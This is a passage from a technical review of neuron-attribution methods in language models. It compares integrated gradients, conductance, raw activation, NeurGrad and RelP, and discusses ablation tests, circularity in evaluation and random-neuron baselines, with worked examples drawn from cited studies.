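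Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) point out in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that such scores sum to the effect of ablating the whole layer, but need not match the effect of ablating only some of its neurons. A shortlist of two to five neurons is a very small part of a layer, so although joint scores are a sensible way to find candidates, a researcher still has to ablate those neurons to find out what they do.

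### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a third path. They leave the hidden neurons alone and scale the input of the network from its reference to its actual value, so that the hidden activations change as a consequence. They named the resulting score conductance, because it measures how much of the credit for the output flows through a neuron on its way to the inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that a neuron's total conductance simplifies to

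$$\text{Cond}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation when the input has moved a fraction $\alpha$ of the way. In practice, a researcher multiplies each change in the activation by the slope at that point and adds up the products. If a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 2 and then to 5, and the slopes after the two steps are 0.1 and 0.02, its conductance is roughly $0.1\times 2 + 0.02\times 3 = 0.26$.

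The same formula describes ordinary integrated gradients on a layer if the activations move in a straight line. With conductance, they may rise, fall or stay at zero until late in the path. Multiplying a layer's activations by 0.5 can create a combination that no input would produce. Conductance avoids this by scaling the input and letting the network compute the activations, although a half-scaled word vector doesn't correspond to a real word.

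Conductance is complete for any layer that all the information has to pass through. In a transformer, the residual stream carries much of the information around each feed-forward network, so the conductances of the network's neurons account only for the part of the change that runs through them.

Dhamdhere's group compared several scores with the effect of ablation in Inception, an image classifier. A filter in this model is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places. On 100 images, they ablated the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time. The correlation between a filter's score and the damage from ablating it was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for plain activation. The group had expected gradient times activation to do well, since removing a single filter is much like taking a gradient with a large step. A score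 computed by moving each filter alone from zero would have matched the damage perfectly, by the identity above.

Conductance did better at finding filters that characterise a whole class of images. The group picked five filters with each method and trained a simple classifier on them. Averaged over four sets of labels, accuracy was 68.9% with conductance, 56.9% with gradient times activation and 46.5% with plain activation. So the best score depends partly on whether the goal is to predict the effect of removing one unit or to find units that are informative about a category.

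The name Neuron Integrated Gradients refers to two different methods. Shrikumar and colleagues used it for their method, which attributes the model's output to its hidden neurons. In Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, the NeuronIntegratedGradients class attributes the activation of one neuron, chosen by the user, to the inputs. Applied to a Dublin neuron, it would show which words in the prompt activate the neuron, not whether the neuron affects the answer. Someone who uses this class by mistake can notice quickly because its result has the same shape as the input. To rank neurons by their contribution to the output, a user needs one of Captum's layer methods, such as LayerConductance, which returns the total conductance of each hidden neuron.

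### Which reference to start from

Dai and colleagues started from zero, the most common choice. If every neuron in a layer is set to zero, the layer adds only a constant to the residual stream. The other layers still contribute, so the probability of "Dublin" may stay well above zero, whereas a good reference for a network's inputs should bring it close to zero.

The joint scores therefore sum to a separate total in each layer. Suppose the intact model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.40, and zeroing layer 3 lowers it to 0.38 while zeroing layer 11 lowers it to 0.10. The joint scores of the 3,072 neurons in layer 3 then sum to 0.02, and those in layer 11 sum to 0.30. A threshold of 0.2 times the highest score in the whole model will tend to select neurons from layer 11. This is reasonable for finding influential neurons, but it is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.

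Starting from zero also gives neurons credit for activity that carries no information about the question. If a neuron's activation is 6.0 on every text and this helps the model produce sensible words, raising it from zero to 6.0 will increase the probability of "Dublin" and give the neuron a positive score. Starting from the neuron's typical activation would give it a score of zero, because its activation on this prompt is also 6.0.

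Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, replaced the zero reference with activations from altered prompts. They wanted one method that would suit both multilingual BERT and multilingual GPT. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is", they replaced one word at a time, using the mask token, which normally marks a blank, in BERT and the end-of-text token in GPT. The activations on each altered prompt served as the reference for the replaced word. They computed a neuron's score for each word, added these scores, and divided the sum by the total for all neurons in the layer.

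This idea is appealing because a neuron gets credit only if the words of the question change its activation. But the paper gives two inconsistent formulas. The definition correctly multiplies the average slope by the difference between the actual activation and the reference, while the sum for computing the score multiplies it by the actual activation. For a neuron that goes from 4 to 5, this makes the score five times too large. A neuron that stays at 6.0 should get a score of zero but gets six times its slope. If the group's software follows the second formula, the scores aren't complete, and the new reference affects only the points at which the program measures slopes.

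Dividing by the layer's total can also distort the scores. If positive and negative scores in a layer nearly cancel, the total is close to zero and some neurons get enormous shares. If the total is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign of every score. A single threshold for all layers could then select a neuron because of the other neurons' scores in its layer.

### Is the integration worth its cost?

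Integrated gradients takes longer than a plain gradient, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) measured 19.3 seconds for integrated gradients on Meta's Llama 2 7B, against 0.15 seconds for the plain gradient. They left the method out of their tests on the 70-billion-parameter version because it needed too much memory. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* also cites the computation required as an obstacle to using the method on models with millions of neurons.

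The joint version takes little computation, though, compared with ablating every neuron separately. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) used Neuron Integrated Gradients on three models that rank search results, partly because ablation is hard to scale to a study of that size. They say the method's main weakness is that it identifies important neurons without revealing what those neurons do.

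In some settings the extra steps make little difference to accuracy. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of neurons in a layer that differed most from their reference activations, then compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Integrated gradients and a single gradient multiplied by the difference in activation had errors within 0.2% of each other in both layers tested. Integrated gradients with ten steps took about 41 times as long, although better software could narrow this gap. The researchers warn against generalising, because a single gradient fails when the output levels off, a problem they had partly avoided by measuring scores before the softmax.

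Dai's group measured the probability after the softmax, which levels off as it approaches 1. If the model is already 99% sure of "Dublin", all the slopes are small. But the softmax shrinks them by roughly the same factor for every neuron, so a single gradient could still rank the neurons of one prompt in much the same order. The threshold in step 3 is relative, so the shrinking wouldn't affect it. The integral matters more when the effects of individual neurons level off at different points, as with the invented neuron that has an activation of 5.

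Zhao and colleagues looked for such curves directly. They took prompts that seven models answered correctly, shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons up and down in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the right word after each shift. They called a neuron linear if the correlation between shift and probability was at least 0.95 within two units on either side of the actual activation. They found that 92% of neurons were linear in the base version of BERT, 97% in Llama 2 7B and 65% in Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest figure.

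If the probability changes in a straight line as a neuron's activation goes from zero to its actual value, the slope is constant, so a single gradient times the activation gives the same score as the integral for a neuron that moves alone. The result therefore suggests that integration is often unnecessary when neurons are moved one at a time. It is weaker evidence about the joint path, on which thousands of neurons move at once. When Zhao's group shifted up to 4,096 neurons together, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in probability fell, though it stayed at 0.7 or above for shifts of up to half a unit.

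Even a single neuron with a correlation of 0.95 can have a considerably curved response. A neuron with $P(w) = 1 - e^{-0.6w}$ and an activation of 2 would count as linear, although its curve is eleven times as steep at one end of the tested range as at the other. Its slope times its activation is 0.36, while the true change is 0.70. Few neurons are likely to be that curved. An earlier report, *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga), used a stricter threshold of 0.99 and still found that at least 89% of neurons passed in each of six models. For a curve of the same shape that just meets this threshold, the single-gradient estimate is too low by about a quarter.

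A more serious limitation is that the test only covers activations within two units of a neuron's actual value. For a neuron with an activation of 6, that leaves out most of the path from zero. The test covers the smallest share of the path for neurons with the largest activations, which are also likely to score highly. The earlier report separately tested the 1,000 neurons with the steepest gradients and found an average correlation close to 0.99 within two units, so the straight lines aren't limited to neurons with little effect. But choosing neurons by their gradient misses those whose effect has already levelled off, and integration was designed to handle these neurons.

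Zhao and colleagues also proposed NeurGrad, a fast method that estimates a neuron's slope from a single gradient. They had found that gradients predicted the size of the measured slopes very well, with an average correlation of 0.961, but often had the opposite sign, so NeurGrad multiplies the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation. The sign mismatch is puzzling because they explain the straight lines by saying that any smooth function looks straight over a short distance, and in that case the gradient and the slope should agree in sign as well as in size. The formula in the earlier report also has an extra minus sign, which reverses its estimates relative to the later ones. The mismatch may come from how the group implemented the shifts or the gradients, so the finding of near-linear effects is easier to rely on than the correction.

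NeurGrad predicted the measured slopes better than integrated gradients did, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.54 in Llama 2 7B. However, the two methods measure different things. If a neuron has an activation of 0.01 and a steep slope, raising its activation by one unit has a large effect but setting it to zero has almost none, so integrated gradients correctly gives it a score near zero. NeurGrad is therefore better suited to finding neurons that can be used to steer an answer, and integrated gradients to finding neurons whose current activity supports the answer.

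The slopes that Zhao's group measured were spread widely across the network. When they ranked the neurons by slope size and added up the sizes, the total grew steadily until every neuron was included, so no small group accounted for nearly all of it. About half of the randomly sampled neurons raised the probability of the right answer when their activation increased, and about half lowered it. If integrated-gradient scores are spread similarly, a shortlist of two to five knowledge neurons is the top of a long ranking, and the neurons just below the cut-off may matter almost as much.

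## Which method finds neurons that matter more to the answer?

Integrated gradients usually finds neurons that matter more to the answer than plain activation does. When Dai and colleagues compared the two in BERT, zeroing the neurons found by integrated gradients lowered the probability of the right word about twenty times as much as zeroing those found by activation. Part of that lead comes from the design of the test. In later comparisons, the size of the lead depended on what the researchers measured after removing the neurons, and in one of them, so did which method did better.

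### The original comparison

Dai's group ran both methods on 27,738 facts from 34 relations, using 253,448 prompts. For the activation baseline, they replaced each neuron's integrated-gradients score with its raw activation at the blank and kept the rest of the procedure, including how they tuned the thresholds. The two methods selected nearly the same number of neurons per fact, so neuron count gave neither an advantage in the later tests.

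| | Integrated gradients | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Change in the answer's probability when zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Mean activation on text with subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
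| Mean activation on text with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Mean activation on random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The percentages are relative. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.40, the average fall from removing the integrated-gradients neurons would lower it to 0.28, and the average fall from removing the activation neurons would lower it to 0.394. The knowledge neurons clearly matter, but without them BERT still gives the right word about 70% of its original probability on average. For one relation, which links a product to its developer, zeroing the activation neurons even made the right answer more likely.

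### Neurons that are active on everything

Two facts from different relations, such as Ireland's capital and a footballer's birthplace, share almost half of the neurons selected by activation, but only about 2% of those selected by integrated gradients. That 2% is still some 200 times the overlap expected between two random sets of four neurons.

The activation figures in the table come from a separate collection of text. For each fact, Dai and colleagues used Bing to find up to ten texts that mention both the subject and the answer, and hid the answer. They also collected up to ten texts per fact that mention the subject but not necessarily the answer, and hid a random word in each. A third group consisted of random prompts. The neurons selected by integrated gradients were active on the first group, but their activations were close to zero on the other two. The neurons selected by activation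 were highly active on all three groups, and only 9% less active on the random prompts than on the first group.

The overlap and the steady activity show that ranking BERT's neurons by raw activation mostly finds a small set that are highly active on any text, with many of the same ones appearing for every fact. Later layers can't use a neuron whose activation barely changes to distinguish a question about Ireland from one about Kuwait. Such a neuron could still be essential to the model in some general way, as a few extreme units are in other models, but zeroing about four of these neurons had little effect on BERT's answers.

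This is evidence against ranking by raw activation more than against activation-based selection in general. A contrastive score, which Dai's group didn't try, would have ranked most of these neurons lower because it subtracts activity on control text. The neurons they selected by raw activation still carried some information, since their activation was 0.160 higher on text with the answer than on text with only the subject. The difference was 0.466 for the integrated-gradients neurons.

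The scale of these figures is uncertain. BERT's activation function, GELU, can't output anything below about −0.17, yet the paper lists average activations as low as −0.59 for single prompts. The figures may be sums over a fact's neurons or values from before GELU is applied, but the comparison between kinds of text is valid in either case.

### Is the comparison circular?

Integrated-gradients scores are based on how much the answer's probability falls when neurons go to zero. Dai and colleagues then zeroed the top-scoring neurons and measured the same probability, apparently on the same prompts. Activation scores don't depend on the answer, so integrated gradients was almost certain to do better on this test.

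Zeroing the neurons lowered the probability of the answer, but the test used the same wordings of the question that were used to choose the neurons. It therefore doesn't show whether the neurons would matter on a new wording. Requiring a neuron to score well on most of a fact's wordings makes it more likely that the neuron would also matter on new ones, but it doesn't replace testing on them.

The size of the fall is more informative than which method won. Removing the four neurons that integrated gradients scored highest, out of 36,864, made a visible difference, which it might not have done if the method had spread its scores very thinly.

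The objection also applies in part to the doubling result. Integrated gradients measures slopes between zero and the actual activation, and doubling goes beyond that range. But Zhao and colleagues found that the answer's probability changes almost linearly with the activation of most single neurons. If the change is linear, doubling a neuron's activation has an equal and opposite effect to zeroing it. The results, +31.17% for doubling and −29.03% for zeroing, seem to fit this pattern, so the doubling result adds little to the zeroing result.

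The overlap result avoids that problem because it doesn't involve the answer's probability after an intervention, but it has a different weakness. Integrated gradients takes the answer word into account, so it may pick different neurons for "Dublin" and "Asia" even if those neurons merely favour the two words. Facts from different relations usually have different answers, so we would expect low overlap between them whether the neurons are for words or for facts.

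The best evidence comes from the test on web text that the researchers hadn't used to select neurons. The test measured activation, which should, if anything, favor the activation method. But the control is imperfect because the hidden word was always the answer, such as a city, in the first group and a random word, which could be "the" or a verb, in the subject-only group. A neuron that becomes active whenever a place name would fit the blank could be more active in the first group without any connection to the fact.

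Individual examples avoid this problem because the hidden word is the same in each. The four neurons for Kuwait and Asia averaged an activation of 6.63 on a sentence that called Kuwait one of the smallest countries in Asia, and −0.59 on one about a distribution company called Noor Asia. The paper shows such examples for only three facts. A better control would hide a word of the same kind as the answer in every text. Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts through their knowledge neurons, but they compared those neurons with random ones, not with neurons selected by activation.

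A fair removal test would split each fact's wordings. With nine of them, a researcher could select neurons and tune the thresholds on five, then zero the neurons on the other four. The test should also include:

- the same number of random neurons
- neurons from a contrastive activation score
- facts that the neurons should leave alone, such as the capitals of other countries
- a second measure, such as whether the right word is still the model's first choice

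Integrated gradients might well do best on this test too. A win here would show that a neuron's estimated influence on some wordings predicts its influence on others.

### Why the most active neurons can work against the answer

In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Zeping Yu and Sophia Ananiadou compared eight neuron scores that don't need gradients. They took TriviaQA questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, and kept those for which the model ranked the right word in its top ten and above other words of the same kind. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they zeroed the ten feed-forward neurons with the highest scores.

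Their own score measures how much a neuron would raise the log probability of the answer $y$ if the model stopped at that layer:

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid x_{\text{mid}} + h_i v_i) - \log p(y \mid x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the running sum just before the feed-forward network adds its output, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ when the model's output matrix and softmax are applied directly to $x$. The score requires only one ordinary run of the model, but it doesn't include the effect of what later layers do with the neuron's contribution.

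| Score used to pick ten neurons | Answer's probability in GPT-2 large | Answer's probability in Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Rise in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Rise in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation × answer's rank score | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Answer's rank score | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of $v_i$ | 7.1% | 21.3% |
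| Activation × length of $v_i$ | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Removing the ten most active neurons made the right answer more likely in both models. Weighting activation by the length of $v_i$ hardly helped. In Llama, the average log probability fell slightly even though the average probability rose, probably because the removal raised the answer's probability on sentences where it was already likely and lowered it on some where it wasn't.

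A small example from the same paper shows how a neuron can be more active without helping the answer more. A vocabulary of four words has scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the scores raises the first word's probability to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect, because adding an extra 3 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A neuron's effect depends only on the difference between what it adds to the answer's score and what it adds to the scores of the competing words. A very active neuron may favour a competing word, and removing it then makes the answer more likely.

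Activation does matter once the direction is right. Doubling the first neuron's activation makes it add 6, 2, 2 and 2, which raises the first word's probability from 0.20 to 0.64. Reversing the sign of that contribution lowers the probability almost to zero. In the real models too, the rank score (one divided by the answer's place in the list of words that $v_i$ favours) did much better when Yu and Ananiadou multiplied it by activation.

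The choice between probability and log probability also affected where the important neurons appeared to be. In Llama, scoring by the rise in probability selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, while scoring by log probability selected them from layers 17 to 31. Where a model appears to store facts can therefore depend on the scoring formula, even when two formulas find neurons of similar influence.

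The circularity objection applies here too, because Yu and Ananiadou selected and removed neurons on the same sentence, and the best scores were estimates of the effect on the answer. They acknowledge leaving out gradient-based methods, so their experiment is good evidence against plain activation but doesn't directly test integrated gradients. A high integrated-gradients score doesn't guarantee that removing a neuron will lower the answer's probability. *Darkness Visible* reports that the probability rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points when the top 20 neurons in GPT-2's last layer were removed.

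### Influence on one question or on all of them

A neuron can lower the probability of the right answer because it affects every answer. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, checked for this in Llama 2 7B. They turned 552 exam questions in six school subjects and 600 questions in six languages into multiple-choice questions, so the model only had to produce a letter. Integrated gradients needs a single output, so this format let them use it on facts whose answers run to several words.

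They zeroed each question's neurons and measured the average change in the probability of the correct letter, both on that question and on unrelated ones. The ratio of the two changes is 1 if the neurons matter as much to unrelated questions as to their own. They also counted how often zeroing the neurons flipped an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Neurons zeroed | Ratio, subjects | Ratio, languages | Answers flipped, subjects | Answers flipped, languages |
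|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Activation | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.8% | 16.0% |
| Integrated gradients with filters | 5.6 | 36.0 | 18.2% | 24.8% |

Neurons chosen by activation were no better than random neurons at flipping answers, while those chosen by integrated gradients were much better. But on the subject questions, the neurons from integrated gradients affected unrelated questions just as strongly as the questions they were chosen for. The multiple-choice format is a likely cause. If the answer is "B", a neuron that favours the letter B gets a high score, whatever the question is about. The researchers examined neurons shared by many questions and found some that promote "B", "C", punctuation marks and words like "and".

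Their remedy was to multiply each neuron's score by a factor that shrinks as the neuron turns up for more questions:

$$\log\frac{\text{number of questions}}{\text{number of questions that select the neuron} + 1}$$

With 552 questions and natural logarithms, the factor is 4.0 for a neuron selected for 9 questions and 0.69 for one selected for 275. They then dropped every neuron selected for more than 30% of the questions. This applies the idea behind a contrastive activation score to gradients, and it made a large difference to both measures. Neurons that are useful for every question are therefore a problem for integrated gradients, just as neurons that are always active are a problem for activation.

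The ratio can mislead because it hides the size of the effects. Neurons that change the right answer's probability by 0.2% and other answers' by 0.1% get a ratio of 2 despite having almost no effect, and a ratio of 36 may be high largely because its denominator is tiny. When the researchers doubled activations, even random neurons had a ratio of 2.0 on the language questions. The number of flipped answers is easier to interpret, though the researchers counted flips on the same questions they had used to find the neurons.

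One experiment did use new questions. The researchers pooled the selected neurons for a subject and tried to predict the right option from their activity alone. This worked for 96% of biology questions, 67% of chemistry questions and 89% of geography questions, nearly as well as asking the whole model and far above the 25% expected from guessing. So the selected neurons carry information that generalises to new questions. But the experiment had no pool of random or activation-selected neurons for comparison, and a large enough pool of those might have predicted the answers equally well.

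### When activation does more damage

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that choosing neurons by activation identified more important ones than choosing by gradient, the opposite of what Dai's group found. In three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, they zeroed up to 1,000 neurons, chosen by activation, by gradient size or at random, with ten random draws. They then measured perplexity on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Removing the most active neurons raised perplexity more than removing those with the largest gradients, whose effect soon levelled off.

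This doesn't show that activation beats integrated gradients. Qin's group ranked neurons by the gradient alone, so a neuron with a large gradient and an activation of zero could rank first, although zeroing it changes nothing. A method also scores better on perplexity over ordinary text if it finds neurons that matter for every input, and neurons that are active on every input are good candidates.

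The group's main result shows that a fall in the answer's probability can be misleading. They added noise to a model's input, ranked units by how much their activations shifted, and zeroed units from the top of the list until the model collapsed. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further collapsed after they zeroed three units. On a question about the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after they zeroed one unit, 0.46 after two and 0.000005 after three.

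In a simple removal test, these three units matter more to the fact about Paris than any knowledge neuron Dai's group found in BERT matters to its fact. But without them the model also scored zero on all seven benchmarks, from programming to graduate-level science. The comparison with BERT isn't exact, because most of the units Qin and colleagues identified were entries in the vector that a feed-forward network adds to the residual stream, not hidden neurons. Still, a removal test needs unrelated questions as a control before a large drop can be treated as a sign of specific knowledge.

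### Multiplying activation by the gradient

When the answer's probability changes roughly linearly with a neuron's activation, the effect of zeroing the neuron is close to its activation times the gradient, so either factor alone is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Integrated gradients combines the two, and multiplying the activation by a single gradient approximates integrated gradients with less compute.

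Han and colleagues used a version of this product to find their language neurons. They replaced the activation with the difference between the neuron's activations on two sentences, such as one about "keys" and one about a "key". The difference is large if the neuron detects whether the noun is plural, and the gradient is large if the model's choice of verb depends on the neuron. This excludes neurons that are always active, because their activation is the same on both sentences.

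The approximation can fail badly on some tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the single-gradient product in a benchmark that ranked whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks rather than neurons. A higher score means that the top-ranked parts preserve more of the model's performance. The two methods scored almost the same on four tests of verb agreement; on one of them, integrated gradients scored 1.25 and the product scored 1.21. On four arithmetic tests, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, but the product scored only 0.14 on each.

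Even so, activation times gradient works better than activation alone for finding groups of neurons that act together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared scores by their coverage, a measure that relies on causal tests of the groups. Activation times gradient had the highest coverage, at 9.94%, and gradients alone did worse. Three scores based only on activation, including one that weighted activation by the length of the neuron's output vector, did worse still and fell slightly below a baseline that shuffled neurons between groups within each layer.

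Changing the score used to rank neurons can also change the conclusion. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons on 32 sentences per language, zeroed the top fraction, and measured how much worse each model predicted 12 other sentences per language. When they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, removing the Chinese neurons hurt predictions of Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt predictions of English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

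They repeated the experiment in nine models, this time ranking neurons by the difference in their activation between the languages. The Chinese neurons had a significant selective effect in seven models, and the English neurons also in seven. A researcher who used only the first ranking might conclude that English has no neurons of its own in most models, while the second would suggest that both languages usually do. Wu's group describes this as a flip, but the equal counts suggest that the difference between the languages disappeared rather than reversed.

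The test sentences were new, so circularity can't explain these results. But the comparison doesn't settle which ranking finds the more influential neurons, because for the activation ranking the researchers report the number of significant results, not the size of the damage. A weaker claim held in every model under the gradient-based ranking. When the researchers added the two selective effects together, removing a language's neurons hurt that language more than the other.

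A researcher can also apply the two criteria one after the other. Sato and Takagi (2025) did this in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, using MiniGPT-4, a model that writes captions for images. They painted an object, such as a bear or a banana, out of each photo. They first selected the neurons whose activation differed enough between the original and edited photos, then kept those with a high product of activation and gradient for the object's name.

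To test the neurons, they added strong random noise to the activations and checked whether the caption still named the object, including in other photos of the same thing. They also checked whether captions of photos of different objects were still right. Both checks are scored from 0 to 1.

| Selection method | Target object disappears from caption | Other objects remain in captions |
|---|---|---|
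| Activation difference, then gradient | 0.771 | 0.696 |
| Gradient-based rival | 0.746 | 0.374 |
| Rival based on activations and weights | 0.372 | 0.735 |

The gradient-based method suppressed the target almost as well but damaged other captions much more. Some of its success came from the model breaking down. Adding noise to the neurons it selected for "bear" made the model produce a long row of capital Rs, which counted as suppression because it didn't mention a bear. The method without gradients left other captions intact but often failed to remove the target. Using both criteria gave the best balance between suppressing the target and preserving other captions.

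Sato and Takagi set both thresholds by hand for each object, which leaves a lot of room for adjustment. The noise had a scale of 40 to 120, far larger than the thresholds of about 1 to 2.5 for the activation differences they used to select neurons. The experiment therefore shows the effect of forcing extreme values into these neurons, which is different from removing them.

### A faster alternative to integrated gradients

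Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used separate data to select and evaluate neurons, as the original comparison should have done. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, such as one beginning "The parents" and one beginning "The parent", and evaluated the selected neurons on 40 new pairs. For integrated gradients, they used the neuron's activation on the other sentence of the pair as the reference, instead of zero.

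They compared integrated gradients, which they ran with ten backward passes through the network, with RelP, which needs only one. RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient, but it computes the gradient as if certain parts of the network were constant, including the attention weights and the divisor that rescales the residual stream.

The treatment of SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's feed-forward networks, shows why this can help. SiLU multiplies its input $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, a number between 0 and 1. At $z = 2$, $\sigma(z)$ is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, more than the actual output. Holding $\sigma(z)$ fixed at 0.881 makes the slope 0.881, and multiplying that by 2 gives 1.76, the exact change in output from $z = 0$. Integrated gradients would reach the same figure by averaging slopes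 along the path.

RelP also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities, as in gated feed-forward networks. Each factor then gets half the credit for the product. Integrated gradients gives the same split when both factors rise from zero together.

Arora's group tested the selected neurons both by keeping only those neurons and by removing them, and replaced the activations of ablated neurons with their mean. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting. About 200 neurons selected by RelP were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. The group counted the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two neurons, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

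This is stronger evidence than a suppression test on the selection prompts, and it shows that integrated gradients isn't the best available method even for finding influential neurons. But it is limited as a guide to knowledge neurons because the new sentences followed the same templates as the old ones, the task was grammar, and the comparison didn't include a ranking by activation.

The group also applied RelP to 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Scaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state in most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron matters a great deal to the answer "Austin", but it affects answers that are capitals of other states in much the same way.

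## Why compare with random neurons, and how should they be drawn?

A comparison with random neurons shows whether a selection method works better than picking the same number of neurons at random. It is most informative when researchers draw many random sets and match them to the selected neurons in properties such as layer and activation. Few studies do both. Dai and colleagues used random neurons in only one of their experiments.

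### Would any set of this size have done the same?

Changing selected neurons may affect a model's output little more than changing random ones would, so the two effects need to be compared. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity predicts that a language model is about to answer a medical question wrongly. Changing the activity of these neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on their measure (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.019). Changing random neurons shifted it by 0.008, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Much of the effect may therefore have come simply from disturbing the model.

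Removing random neurons usually does less damage than removing selected ones, because networks tolerate the loss of most small sets. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found 90 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that were highly active on four very different kinds of prompt, including mathematics and programming. A unit here is a row or column of an attention or feed-forward matrix. Zeroing the 90 units, 0.0072% of the total, lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.3% to zero. Zeroing 90 random units lowered it only to 70.6%, so this model doesn't normally collapse when it loses 90 units.

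Random removal isn't always harmless, though. Zeroing 126 random units in Qwen3-8B left its MMLU score unchanged but cut its accuracy on a mathematics test from 94.2% to 63.8%. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, zeroing 2,090 random units raised perplexity on web text from 27 to 417. A random set of that size would include about three of the 2,090 units that Ji's group found critical, unless the researchers excluded them. Such overlap can't explain the Qwen3-8B result, because a random set there would contain a critical unit only about 1% of the time. The group reports a single figure per model for random removal, so these may have been unlucky draws.

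Random neurons are also a useful comparison when studying what information a set of neurons contains, because information can be spread so widely that a random set carries it too. Vankadaru and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict wrong answers from the activations in one layer. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models, probes scored between 0.767 and 0.863 on selected neurons and between 0.763 and 0.859 on 500 random neurons. Selection helped mainly in sets of fewer than about 50 neurons, and the advantage disappeared by about 300. The random sets also scored higher than the whole layer, probably because thousands of extra inputs let the probe fit noise.

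Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found much the same for grammar. They trained probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested them on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences written for linguistic research. Their "neurons" are entries in the vectors that pass between layers. They selected between 0.01% and 0.5% of these entries and compared each selection with random sets of the same size over 30 random seeds. Probes using the random sets were also useful, but the advantage of the selected entries grew as the sets shrank. Probes using the selected entries still worked well at the smallest size, about ten entries.

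An invented example shows why the AUROC gap between selected and random neurons depends on the number of neurons in each set. Suppose that each random neuron's average activation differs by 0.2 standard deviations between right and wrong answers, that each selected neuron's differs by 0.6, and that the neurons' noise is independent. Summing the activations of $n$ neurons multiplies the separation by $\sqrt{n}$. With four neurons, the AUROC is 0.61 for the random set and 0.80 for the selected set. With 256 neurons, it is 0.99 for the random set and almost 1 for the selected set. The selected neurons are three times as informative at both sizes, but the gap nearly disappears in the larger sets because both scores are close to the maximum of 1. Real neurons share much of their noise, so their scores level off well below 1, but the gap can still close as the sets grow.

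### The random neurons in the original study

Dai and colleagues compared knowledge neurons with random ones when they tried to rewrite facts. For each relation they sampled ten facts that BERT knew, and picked a new answer of the same type for each, such as a different city. They discarded neurons that at least 10% of the relation's facts shared, to protect those facts, and edited the output vector $v_i$ of each of the roughly four neurons that they used:

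$$v_i^{\text{new}} = v_i - e_{\text{old}} + 8\,e_{\text{new}}$$

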